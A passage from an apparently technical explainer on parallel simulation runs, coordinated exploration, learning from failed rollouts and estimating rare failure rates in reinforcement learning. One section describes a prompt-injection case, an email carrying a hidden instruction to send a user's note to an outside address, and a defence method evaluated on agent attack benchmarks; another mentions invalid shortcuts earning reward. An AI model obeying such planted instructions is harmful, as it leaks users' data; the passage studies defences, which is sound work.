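With one car, the engineer can test the middle of the remaining interval each time. The car stops from 50 m, crashes from 25 m and 37.5 m, stops from 43.8 m and 40.6 m, and crashes from 39.1 m and 39.8 m. This places the border between 39.8 m and 40.6 m, which is about as precise as the result from the ten cars.

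A more cautious engineer might start on the safe side, at 99.2 m, and move 0.8 m closer each time. The car stops 75 times, the last time from 40 m, and then crashes from 39.2 m.

| Search | Rounds | Runs | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 cars at once | 1 | 127 | 51 |
| Ten cars at once, twice | 2 | 20 | 8 |
| One car, halving the interval | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| One car, creeping in from the safe side | 76 | 76 | 1 |

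In general, $r$ rounds of $n$ evenly spaced runs narrow an interval of length $L$ to

$$\frac{L}{(n+1)^r}$$

Ten parallel runs make the interval 11 times smaller, while ten runs in sequence, each halving the interval, would make it 1,024 times smaller. The parallel runs are less informative because their results overlap. Once the car that starts from 45.5 m has stopped, the engineer learns nothing from the five cars that started further away.

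If each run takes an hour to set up and crashes do no damage, ten cars finish in two hours and a single car takes seven. If every crash destroys a car, approaching the boundary in small steps is the cheapest search, even though it takes 76 hours. Parallel search therefore suits simulators, where runs take few resources and crashes do no damage.

These figures assume that a run shows only whether the car crashed. An engineer who also measured where the car came to rest would need just one run, because a car that starts braking 100 m from the wall and stops 60 m short of it took 40 m to stop. With Heim and colleagues' running robot, locating the boundary likewise took few failures where there was some warning before it. The figures also assume that nothing is random. If the brakes varied from run to run, the engineer would have to repeat the runs near the boundary.

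Much of the overlap disappears when the cars test different things. Ten cars could drive at ten different speeds, each halving its own interval. After seven rounds, the engineer would have ten points on the failure boundary from 70 runs.

### Copies that all do the same thing

In the opposite case, ten cars all drive at 20 m/s and start braking at 50 m. If nothing is random, the engineer gets the same stop ten times. Real training programs are often closer to this than their designers intend.

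One reason, which Bharthulwar and colleagues studied, is that the copies usually start together. In one of their tasks, a robot arm stacks one cube on another in episodes of 100 steps. If the learner updates the policy every 25 steps, the first batch contains only the opening of the task, the second and third only the middle, and the fourth only the end. Then all the copies reset and the cycle repeats. By the time the learner returns to a stage of the task, it may have partly unlearned that stage. A batch from the opening also contains no examples of a cube falling at the last moment, however many copies there are.

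More copies don't help with this problem. In the cube task, the time needed to reach a 70 per cent success rate stopped falling at around 1,024 copies. In a task where a humanoid carries a box to a table, it rose sharply at 6,144 copies. Bharthulwar and colleagues staggered the copies before training, so that some began at step 0, some at step 25 and so on, and every batch contained all stages of the task. Training time then kept falling beyond 6,000 copies, and results varied less from one training to the next. Staggering made little difference in a walking task, where robots fall at unpredictable moments and so drift out of step by themselves.

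Copies can also be too similar because a shared policy tends to produce similar rollouts even when the starting times differ. On a task in which a robot arm and hand turn an object, Shitanda and colleagues found that a standard algorithm with one policy in all 24,576 copies scored about 1. Singla and colleagues' method, with one leader and five followers in the same number of copies, scored 38.8.

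### What a team of explorers needs

Several policies can still duplicate each other's work. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018), in *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, considered a team of agents that learn in identical copies of an unknown environment and share their observations immediately. They identified three properties that such a team needs to explore efficiently:

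- **Adaptivity:** each agent makes use of new information from the whole team as it arrives.
- **Commitment:** an agent carries out plans that take many steps to produce any information.
- **Diversity:** the agents divide between them the things there are to learn.

A method can easily have two of these properties and lack the third. In all the methods that Dimakopoulou and Van Roy compared, the program uses the shared observations to calculate how probable each possible version of the environment is. Each agent then picks one version and acts as if it were true. The methods differ in how the agent picks.

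In Thompson resampling, every agent draws a new plausible version of the environment at random before each action. This gives the team diversity and adaptivity but no commitment. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy demonstrated the problem with a row of 100 positions, where the agents start in the middle. One end is worth +100 and the other −100, but the agents don't know which is which, and each step on the way carries a small penalty. An agent that redraws its version at every step in effect picks its direction at random. It would need about 2,450 steps on average to reach either end, but it has only 150. Adding more agents made almost no difference, because they all wandered around the middle.

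Another method, concurrent UCRL, has every agent assume the most favourable version of the environment that is still plausible. Each agent commits to its plan, but they all have the same one. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy tested this on a problem with ten separate routes, each with an unknown reward at its end. An agent can't change route after setting out. The method sends every agent down the route with the most uncertain reward until the team has learned enough about it, and then down the next. It needed 100,000 agents to match the average result that methods giving agents different plans achieved with 100.

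### Seed sampling

Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's own method, seed sampling, has all three properties. (The seed here is a random number that belongs to one agent, not the number that fixes a whole training run.) It works as follows:

1. Before the start, each agent draws its own random seed and keeps it throughout.
2. The agents put all their observations into a shared pool, from which the program calculates the current best estimate of each unknown quantity and how uncertain it is.
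3. Before each action, an agent combines its seed with the shared estimate to get its own version of the environment.
4. It works out the best policy for that version, takes one action and adds the result to the pool.

For a single unknown quantity with a bell-shaped uncertainty, the third step is

$$\hat{\theta}_k = \mu + \sigma z_k$$

Here $\mu$ is the team's current estimate, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, $z_k$ is the seed of agent $k$, and $\hat{\theta}_k$ is the value that agent acts on.

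Suppose the unknown quantity is the strength of the car's brakes. The team's first estimate is 5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 1, and two agents have the seeds +1 and −1. The agent with seed +1 acts as if the brakes provided 6 m/s², and the agent with seed −1 acts as if they provided 4 m/s². When more observations have reduced the standard deviation to 0.1, the same seeds give 5.1 and 4.9. The agents use different values because their seeds differ. Each agent keeps its value until new observations arrive, because its seed is fixed. Both values move towards the truth as the shared estimate improves.

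In the row of 100 positions, about half the agents set out for each end. The first to arrive shows the whole team which end is good, and agents heading for the bad end can turn round in time. A few agents may lose 100 points, but the others avoid that loss. If the bad end were a crash, this would be an efficient but unsafe way to find it. Seed sampling doesn't limit the harm an agent can do. In the car example, the agent that assumes it can brake at 6 m/s² starts braking 33 m from the wall and hits it if the true figure is 5 m/s².

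In a more complicated test, 10,000 agents looked for the most rewarding ten-step path through a random network of 100 points. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy measured regret, the shortfall in the agents' reward compared with the best possible path. Concurrent UCRL had 49.9 per cent more regret than seed sampling, and Thompson resampling had 191 per cent more. At least in this problem, a lack of commitment increased regret much more than a lack of diversity did.

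### The pole and the cart

These test problems are artificial, and the agents in them know almost everything except a few rewards. *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou, Osband and Van Roy, 2018) uses a more realistic problem. A pole hangs from a cart on a rail, and the agent has to swing it up and keep it upright by pushing the cart left or right. The agent chooses an action 50 times a second for 20 seconds. Each push lowers the reward by 0.01, and each step with the pole upright and steady adds 1. Until an agent has swung the pole all the way up, it sees pushes only lower its reward, so short-sighted learners tend to stop pushing.

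Each of the other three methods in the comparison lacked one of the properties. Concurrent UCRL lacked diversity, and Thompson resampling lacked commitment. PSRL lacked adaptivity, because each agent draws one plausible version of the environment at the start and keeps it to the end, whatever the others discover. After the 20 seconds, a test agent used everything the team had learned. Its score rose quickly as the team grew with seed sampling, but much more slowly or not at all with the other three methods.

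This version divided the pole's angle and speed into a grid of states, which becomes impractical with more variables. Dimakopoulou and colleagues therefore built a second version with neural networks, in which the agent also had to keep the cart near the centre of the rail. Each network starts from its own random weights and adds its own fixed noise to the rewards in the shared records, so different agents learn different things from the same data. The whole team shared up to 30 networks. The agents learned to balance the pole, and their average reward rose with team size.

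For comparison, 100 agents used a standard method with epsilon-greedy exploration, taking a random action one time in ten. None of them received a reward. This shows that a hundred agents acting partly at random can be no better than one when success takes a long series of coordinated pushes. The result is weaker evidence for seed sampling in particular, because the neural-network test compared it only with this method.

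### Rewarding agents for spreading out

Seed sampling produces diversity through random numbers, whereas De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity In Parallel Agents*, train for it directly. Their agents' only task is to visit as many different states as possible, as evenly as possible, so that the records will be useful for tasks chosen later.

They measure evenness with entropy, which is zero if an agent spends all its time in one state and highest if it divides its time equally between all of them. Let $d_i$ be the share of time that agent $i$ spends in each state, and $\bar{d}$ the average of these shares over all $m$ agents. The entropy $H$ of the whole team splits into two parts:

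$$H(\bar{d}) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} H(d_i) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D_{KL}(d_i \,\|\, \bar{d})$$

The first part is how widely each agent explores on average. The second is how much each agent differs from the team, where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The second part reaches its maximum, $\log m$, when no two agents visit the same state.

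Suppose two agents explore two rooms with eight states each. If each agent covers a different room evenly, the first part is $\log 8 \approx 2.08$ and the second is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, for a total of 2.77. If both agents cover both rooms evenly, the first part is $\log 16 \approx 2.77$ and the second is zero. The two teams therefore do equally well in the long run. But an agent with only eight steps can't cover sixteen states, and two agents that both roam everywhere may well visit the same ones. Agents that keep to separate rooms avoid this overlap, so dividing the rooms helps most when runs are short or expensive.

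In De Paola and colleagues' algorithm, every agent has its own policy and its own copy of the environment. After each set of rollouts, the program pools the states that all the agents visited and calculates the entropy of the pool. Every agent then receives this one number in place of a reward. An agent that visits the same states as the others adds little to the entropy, so the agents learn to go to different places.

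De Paola and colleagues tested teams of two, four and six agents in small grid worlds with 43 states, laid out either as a maze or as two rooms joined by a corridor. Episodes lasted eight or ten steps. They compared each team with a single agent given as many rollouts as the whole team, and ran each training five times. The teams visited more states and did so more evenly. Individual team members also behaved more predictably than the single agent, which had to act more randomly to cover the same ground. A separate learner trained only on the recorded data could reach far more of the possible goals when the data came from a team than when it came from the single agent. Each additional agent helped less than the one before, probably because the agents soon run out of new states to visit in such a small world. The method has not yet been shown to work on a robot with continuous movements.

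Covering states evenly is also different from finding a boundary. In the search with ten cars, the second round put every car between 36.4 m and 45.5 m. This round would have scored poorly on an entropy measure of spread, but it located the boundary to within a metre. Even coverage is a good start when nobody knows where the failures are. After that, the runs should be concentrated where successes and failures meet.

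### How different is too different

Diversity makes learning harder when one policy has to learn from the others' data. In the leader-follower arrangement, the program weights each follower's action by the probability that the leader would have taken it divided by the probability that the follower would. If a follower takes an action half the time and the leader would take it one time in a hundred, the weight is 0.02, and the leader learns almost nothing from that action.

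Shitanda and colleagues measured how much of the data remained useful after this weighting. On a task where a robot hand turns an object, 2.2 per cent remained useful under Singla and colleagues' method, equivalent to the data from about 550 of the 24,576 copies. Some followers had drifted so far from the leader that their experience no longer applied to it. Shitanda and colleagues added a penalty that keeps followers close to the leader, which raised the useful share to between 76 and 94 per cent, depending on the penalty's strength. Their full method also rewards followers for being distinguishable from each other, so that they don't all behave alike. It scored higher than Singla and colleagues' method on four of the six hand tasks and about the same on the other two. In simple walking tasks, population-based training learned faster than either method, although it does nothing to keep its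 agents close together.

The best amount of diversity therefore depends on the task and on what the engineer wants from the runs. A crash that only a distant follower would cause does little to improve the leader, so it rightly gets almost no weight. But if the engineer is mapping the failure boundary, that crash may be the only record from its part of the state space, so it is worth keeping even if the learner discards it.

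## Learning from runs that succeed and runs that fail

The simplest way to learn from a batch of rollouts is to copy the successes and discard the failures. If the successes in the car example are all stops from 60 m or more, a learner that copies them can't tell whether 45 m would also have been enough. Failed runs can supply the missing information, but how much depends on how the learner uses them. A learner that only receives a penalty for each crash may learn to stay far from the wall, or not to drive at all. To find the boundary, it has to compare failures and successes with similar starting conditions, such as a crash from 39 m and a stop from 41 m.

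### Using dangerous data only to estimate risk

One option is to keep data from dangerous situations out of the policy update and use them only to train an estimate of risk. Wen, Duan and colleagues (2020) did this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization*, using several simulated cars that shared one policy. Their method, PCPO, has three neural networks: the policy, a value network (the critic), and a risk network, which is an early kind of safety critic that estimates future cost.

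PCPO extends constrained policy optimization (CPO), an earlier method for a single learner. Each CPO update looks for the change in the policy that adds the most reward while keeping the expected cost within its limit. The change also has to be small, because the estimates are reliable only near the current policy. If $x$ is the change in the policy's parameters, the problem is approximately

$$\max_x\ g^T x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^T x \le 0, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\, x^T H x \le \delta$$

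Here $g$ and $b$ describe how reward and cost change with the parameters, and $c$ is how far the current policy exceeds the cost limit. $H$ measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the policy's behaviour, and $\delta$ is the largest change in behaviour allowed.

Sometimes no permitted change brings the cost within the limit. The fastest way to lower the cost is to move in the direction $-H^{-1}b$ until the change reaches its maximum size, which lowers the cost by $\sqrt{2\delta\, b^T H^{-1} b}$. The problem therefore has a solution exactly when

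$$c \le \sqrt{2\delta\, b^T H^{-1} b}$$

Suppose the policy has one parameter, with $H = 1$, $b = 4$ and $\delta = 0.02$. The largest permitted step is 0.2, which cuts the cost by 0.8. One step can therefore remove an excess of 0.5 but not an excess of 1.5.

Wen and colleagues write that a set of data is feasible only when $c$ is positive and $\delta - c^2/(b^T H^{-1} b)$ is negative. This condition describes an excess too large to remove in one step, so they appear to have stated the unsolvable case by mistake. Their expression also lacks the factor 2, so even with the sign reversed, it would reject an excess of 0.7 in the example, which is solvable.

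In each round of PCPO, every car drives for a few steps under the shared policy, and the program checks whether that car's data give a solvable problem. Data from all the cars train the value and risk networks, but only the solvable data train the policy. If no car has solvable data, the program takes the cost-reducing step and ignores reward for that round. A single learner is slowed down because it has to take this step every time it gets into a dangerous state, even if its policy works well everywhere else. With several cars, at least one will usually be in a safer state.

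Wen and colleagues first tested PCPO on four cars learning to stay near the centre of a 3 m wide lane at 50 km/h. Leaving the lane added 100 to the cost, and the cost limit was 1. They report that all four cars stayed in the lane throughout five training runs and that PCPO learned about 35 per cent faster than CPO. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that ignores cost, the car left the lane several times during training. If no PCPO car ever left the lane, the recorded cost was always zero and the risk network had no failures to learn from, so this test is evidence for using several learners but not for learning from failure.

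In the second test, three cars crossed an intersection without traffic lights, with one policy controlling the acceleration of all three. PCPO reached the highest possible return after about 800 epochs (rounds of training). CPO took about 1,400 and ended slightly lower. Both kept the cost near the limit of 5, while PPO's cost was about 30. Since each collision cost 50, a cost of 5 still corresponds to roughly one collision in every ten crossings. Several learners gather more data per round than one, and neither test separates the effect of the extra data from the effect of leaving out the unsolvable data.

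The risk network estimates the risk of every action in every state, so an engineer could use it to see where risk starts to rise under the current policy. The policy learns much less about the boundary, because its updates only keep the average cost under a limit and leave out data from the most dangerous states, where learning what to do matters most.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

Developers of language models often train them on problems with answers that a program can check. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares each attempt with the others in its group. Attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the weight

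$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where, over all $G$ attempts in the group, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The update makes attempts with positive weights more likely and attempts with negative weights less likely. If $k$ attempts succeed, each success gets $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$, so the rarer outcome counts for more.

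| Successes out of 8 | Weight of each success | Weight of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt has the same outcome. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that eight attempts include both outcomes is $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$. This is 99 per cent when $p$ is 50 per cent, 57 per cent when $p$ is 10 per cent, and 8 per cent when $p$ is 1 per cent. At a 1 per cent success rate, the model would need 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. GRPO therefore learns most from problems that the model solves about half the time. Chen and colleagues place a policy's failure boundary at the same point when they set their threshold at 0.5.

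Several researchers have tried to make use of groups that teach the model nothing because every attempt failed or every attempt succeeded. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) adds as many as four correct solutions to a group of eight failures and keeps at least four of the failures for comparison. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) adds failures to groups in which every attempt succeeded. It compares three ways of making these failures, and the ones that the model generated in full gave the best average results on eight benchmarks. The benefit apparently depends on the kind of failure added as well as on the difference in scores within the group.

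Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied what comparing successful and failed runs contributes. They trained a small model to reduce a long string of symbols to a single target symbol, using an invented system of rewriting rules so that a program could check every step. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would exceed the output limit, so the model had to discover shortcuts that combined several rules. The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol, so an invalid shortcut could also earn it.

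They compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which copies the successful attempts and discards the rest. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving. Both methods found shortcuts, but many of those from rejection fine-tuning were invalid. A successful attempt can contain a bad step that happened to do no harm, and rejection fine-tuning copies that step along with the rest.

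GRPO can suppress such a step because it also counts how often the step occurs in failures. Suppose four attempts out of eight succeed, and the step appears in one success and three failures. With weights of +1 and −1, its total weight is 1 − 3 = −2, so the step becomes less likely. Rejection fine-tuning sees only the one success and makes the step more likely. In general, if $n$ attempts succeed and a step appears in $k^+$ successes and $k^-$ failures, its total weight is

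$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

The sign depends only on whether the step is more common in successful runs or failed ones. Before GRPO training, the model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each. Afterward, it could reliably solve problems of that difficulty within 16 attempts.

GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same weight, so no single group shows where an attempt went wrong. The bad step can be identified only over many groups, and only if it is more common in failures than in successes. GRPO can therefore move a policy away from its failure boundary without anyone locating it.

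### What failures teach by themselves

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model only to make its correct answers more likely and another only to make its wrong answers less likely, with eight attempts at each of 7,500 mathematics problems. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.

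Training only on failures raised scores above the untrained model's for every number of attempts $k$ up to 256, and often matched PPO and GRPO. Training only on successes raised the score for a single attempt in some tests, but one model trained this way did worse than before training when given more than eight attempts, because it kept giving similar answers.

Zhu and colleagues explain this by tracking where the probability taken from a wrong answer goes. Suppose a model answers "6" with probability 50 per cent, "7" with 30 per cent and "2" with 20 per cent, and "6" is wrong. The update lowers the probability of "6" and raises the other two, with "7" gaining more than "2". "7" gains more because the model already rated it higher, though nothing in the failed attempt shows that it is right. Failures alone teach the model what to avoid, and what it does instead depends on its earlier training.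 A robot that has learned not to brake at 3 m/s² might start braking at 5 or 1 m/s², depending on what it did before.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to tasks with incomplete checks. A program that fails a test has a bug, but one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. On one collection of programming problems, 64.5 per cent of the solutions that passed the available tests were wrong, so rewarding passes would have rewarded many bugs. Xu and colleagues therefore use only the failures to change the model. They scale the penalty by the share of attempts in the group that passed, so if two attempts out of 16 pass, the failures get an eighth of the full penalty. If none pass, there is no penalty, because nothing suggests where the probability taken from the failures should go.

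| Method, one model on the CodeContests problems | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 16 | Solved in 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| Penalising failures only | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that their method lets the model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Zhu and colleagues conclude that penalising failures only refines what a model already knows. Both could be right. A solution that the untrained model finds once in 10,000 attempts usually won't turn up in 512, and removing common mistakes makes it easier to find. For safety, the column for one attempt matters most, because an agent that acts in the real world often can't try again. On the first attempt, the method did little better than no further training.

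Some failures are more useful than others. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained models on multiple-choice questions and found that the models learned more from plausible wrong answers than from other wrong answers. Training on correct answers alone did little to make the plausible mistakes less likely. In the car example, a crash from 39 m narrows down the boundary more than a crash from 5 m. A learner that only copies safe stops learns little from either crash.

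### Finding where a run went wrong

When a robot drops a hammer, tries to pick it up again and runs out of time, GRPO penalizes every action in the rollout equally, including the sensible attempts to recover. In *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that the penalty should end at some point.

They prove that once success has become impossible, the later actions in the rollout contribute nothing to the update on average. Leaving those actions out keeps the average update the same and can make individual updates less noisy. In practice nobody knows exactly when success becomes impossible, so they use a model that interprets video to find the last visible error in each failed rollout that wasn't followed by a recovery. If a rollout has four blocks of actions and the error began somewhere in the second or third, they remove the penalty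 only from the fourth.

The video model chooses the cut-off after processing the whole recording, and the proof does not fully cover choices made with hindsight. In simulation, the method still had a higher average success rate than ordinary GRPO over seven tasks. Actions before the error keep their full penalty, even if nothing was wrong with them.

Chen and colleagues also give credit for the parts of a failed attempt that went well. Their method has three steps, which they call discover, localise and shape. It starts with a robot policy trained on 50 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations of a task.

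The current policy attempts the task in 128 parallel simulations, with random variation added to the robot's movements. Training takes 60 to 80 rounds of 1,024 attempts each, so the robot fails and succeeds tens of thousands of times without touching a real object.

To localise a failure, a program divides each attempt into stages and checks the positions of objects in the simulator to see how far the robot got. Placing a block on a coaster has four stages: reaching the block (worth 0.10), grasping it (0.25), carrying it (0.20) and placing it (0.45). A robot that fails halfway through placing gets a credit of 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.775. Each stage it completed then gets a reward $r$ of 0.775, and the stage where it failed gets 0. A successful attempt earns between 0.9 and 1, depending on its speed.

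The program converts these rewards to labels with $y = 2r - 1$. In the example, the completed stages get +0.55 and the failed stage gets −1. But a robot that fails halfway through the grasp has a credit of only 0.225, so even the reaching stage it completed gets a label of −0.55. The method penalizes the failed stage most, but after an early failure it also discourages the stages the robot completed.

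**Shape.** The robot's neural network produces a movement by starting from random numbers and refining them in five steps. Each step has an average result $\mu$, and the random variation leads to a slightly different actual result $a$. The update changes the average in proportion to

$$y\,(a - \mu)$$

If the average was 2.0 and the actual result was 2.3, a positive label moves the average above 2.0 and a negative label moves it below. Much of the variation had no effect on the outcome, but this should mostly cancel out over many attempts. The robot also keeps practising on the real demonstrations, and its success rate fell by 10 to 13 percentage points when it didn't.

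#### How well it worked

Chen and colleagues checked the stage labels in 192 failed rollouts by comparing them with the point where the robot's chance of success fell below one half. The labels were correct in 78.1 per cent of cases, compared with 52.1 per cent for always guessing the most common stage. They were too early in 14.1 per cent and too late in 7.8 per cent. As training went on, most failures moved from the grasping stage to the final stage of each task.

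They then tested real robots on three tasks: placing the block, sweeping a cube into a dustpan and inserting a plug into a socket. The background, lighting and starting positions differed from those in the demonstrations. The table gives the results for one of the two robot models they tested, with 30 attempts at each task.

| Training | Successes out of 90 | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
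| Copying 100 real demonstrations | 49 | 54.4% | 44.2–64.3% |
| 50 real demonstrations, simulation and PPO | 61 | 67.8% | 57.6–76.5% |
| 50 real demonstrations, simulation and Chen and colleagues' method | 65 | 72.2% | 62.2–80.4% |

The comparison with 100 demonstrations shows that practice in simulation helped more than 50 extra demonstrations did. It doesn't show that finding the failure boundary caused the improvement, because PPO also practised in simulation, and its only feedback was whether each attempt succeeded. The gap between PPO and the new method is four attempts out of 90, and their intervals overlap widely, so chance could easily explain it. The gap was similar for the other robot model, at five attempts. When Chen and colleagues gave PPO the stage labels, its success rate was 70.0 per cent, which is also too close to the other results to tell them apart.

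The evidence that locating the failure helps is stronger in simulation. Their method succeeded in 79.4 per cent of attempts when it used the stage labels and in 67.7 per cent when it used only the final outcome. When they merged the four or five stages into two, the labels were right about the stage in only 44.7 per cent of failures, and success fell to 71.0 per cent.

The method also needs a reasonably competent starting policy. On the plug task, training without demonstrations ended with almost no successes. Random movements hardly ever put a plug in a socket, so there was nothing to contrast with the failures, as in a GRPO group where every attempt fails. The success rate was 46.7 per cent when training started from real demonstrations alone, 60.0 per cent from simulated ones alone, and 70.0 per cent from both.

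Of the methods so far, this one does the most to find the policy's failure boundary, but only the training labels mark it explicitly. The trained robot moves differently near the boundary but can't report how close it is. The labels are only as accurate as the simulator, and they depend on exact positions that only the simulator has. They also depend on stages that a person writes for each task, which takes about two hours.

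### Repairing failed runs

A language-model agent has to read an email from a travel coordinator and add a flight's arrival time to a note. At the bottom of the email, an attacker has added an instruction to send the note to an outside address. The agent prepares to send the note and never adds the arrival time. Telling the agent only that this was wrong could teach it to refuse anything involving email. It would be better to also show it a version of the same run in which it ignores the attacker and adds the arrival time.

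Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, describe a method called FATE that has the model write such versions itself:

1. The current model attempts a set of tasks, and checking programs called verifiers score each run on four points: security, usefulness, avoiding needless refusals and proper use of tools.
2. For each failure, the same model receives the task, the failed run and the verifiers' feedback, and proposes eight repairs.
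3. The program resets the environment, carries out each repair and scores it again.
4. It discards repairs that are not useful enough, refuse needlessly or misuse tools. It then discards any repair that another one matches or beats on every score and beats on at least one.
5. The model learns to imitate the best of the remaining repairs, and a further stage compares groups of eight new repairs, much as GRPO does.

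The process then repeats with the improved model, which fails in different ways. Yin and colleagues ran two rounds in their main tests.

In the email example, the failed run scored 0 for security and 0.25 for usefulness. A repair that refused the whole task might score 1 for security, but the filter would reject it for scoring below the minimum of 0.6 for usefulness. The filter has no minimum for security, so if the only useful repair is unsafe, it passes and the model may learn to imitate it. If a safe repair also passes, the unsafe one should rarely be chosen over it, because the final selection gives security the highest weight on tasks like this.

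Yin and colleagues tested the method on new tasks from two collections. AgentDojo contains legitimate tasks with hidden hostile instructions, and AgentHarm contains harmful requests that the agent should refuse. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, an open language model.

| Training | Hidden attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed under attack | Harmful requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
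| None | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% |
| Imitating the failed runs | 83.4% | 10.8% | 75.0% |
| Imitating repairs without checking them | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Choosing repairs for security alone | 55.2% | 28.6% | 14.1% |
| Full method | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% |

Imitating the failed runs made the model worse. Imitating repairs, even unchecked ones, produced most of the improvement. Checking the repairs cut successful attacks by a further eight percentage points and more than halved obedience to harmful requests. Judging repairs on other criteria as well as security mainly helped the agent complete its tasks. Proposing more repairs per failure also reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, from 63.8 per cent with one proposal to 54.0 per cent with eight and 53.2 per cent with 16.

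The paper's abstract reports that the method cut successful attacks by 33.5 per cent and obedience to harmful requests by 82.6 per cent "compared with strong baselines", but these reductions are relative to the untrained model. On AgentDojo, 54.0 per cent of attacks still succeed against the new method, so the agent is far from safe. The best existing defence that Yin and colleagues tested there, a filter on the agent's tools, did almost as well, letting 55.2 per cent through. The agent completed more tasks with the new method, 39.2 per cent against 31.2 with the filter.

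A smaller intervention can also help. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a model to write tests that expose software bugs. Only 8 to 12 per cent of the model's attempts, all partly successful, went through a special update meant to recover them, but its training score still ended higher than with GRPO alone. Like Hamdan and Yuret's plausible wrong answers, these attempts were failures that came close to success.

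A repair can locate the boundary more precisely than a penalty can. The failed run and its repair begin with the same task in the same environment, so if the model changed only what it had to, they differ only in the action that caused the harm. Similarly, a crash from 39 m and a stop from 41 m show that the boundary lies between those distances. However, the method doesn't require the smallest possible change, so a repair may also avoid harmless actions. The verifiers determine which side of the boundary each run is on, and if they miss a harm, the repair can contain it and the model will learn it as correct behaviour.

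## How many runs it takes to find a rare failure

Comparing failed runs with successful ones works only if there are failures to compare. If a policy fails once in 10,000 runs, an engineer who runs it 1,000 times has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures.

### The chance of seeing a failure

Suppose every run fails with probability $p$, whatever happens in the others. A single run succeeds with probability $1-p$, and $N$ runs all succeed with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

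$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

With $p$ at 1 in 10,000 and $N$ at 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 63 per cent. Such a batch contains one failure on average, but some batches contain two or more, so others must contain none.

| Failure rate | Chance of a failure in 10,000 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
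| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 3,000,000 |

The same formula gives the chance of suffering the failure. Doing the 10,000 runs on public roads would carry a 63 per cent chance of a real crash, the same as the engineer's chance of finding a crash in a simulator.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose 4,096 runs produce no failure. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. The usual way to set an upper limit is to look for the rate at which a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

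$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 4,096 runs, the limit is about 7 in 10,000. A policy with that failure rate would fail about 730 times in a million runs.

With very few runs, the exact formula is better than the approximation. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, use it to plan small medical trials. For example, up to 31 per cent of patients on one cancer drug permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients take the drug with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the upper limit on the rate of hearing loss is 28 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, which is just low enough to suggest that the treatment helps.

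Requiring a test with no failures also rejects many good policies. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, an engineer needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. A policy that fails once in 20,000 runs has half the maximum allowed failure rate, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing those 30,000 runs without a failure.

For very rare accidents, the number of runs needed soon becomes impractical. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company that considers one accident worse than the loss of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the rule of three, the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without an accident before it could be confident that releasing the car was worthwhile.

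### Runs that resemble each other

The rule of three assumes independent runs. Suppose the 4,096 runs come from eight separately trained policies, with 512 runs each. If one policy has a flaw, many of its runs will show it, so a second run of the same policy is less informative than the first run of a new one.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they question several members of one household. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply their correction to language models that attempt the same problem many times. If the outcomes of two runs in a group have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ runs from that group estimate the failure rate as precisely as

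$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

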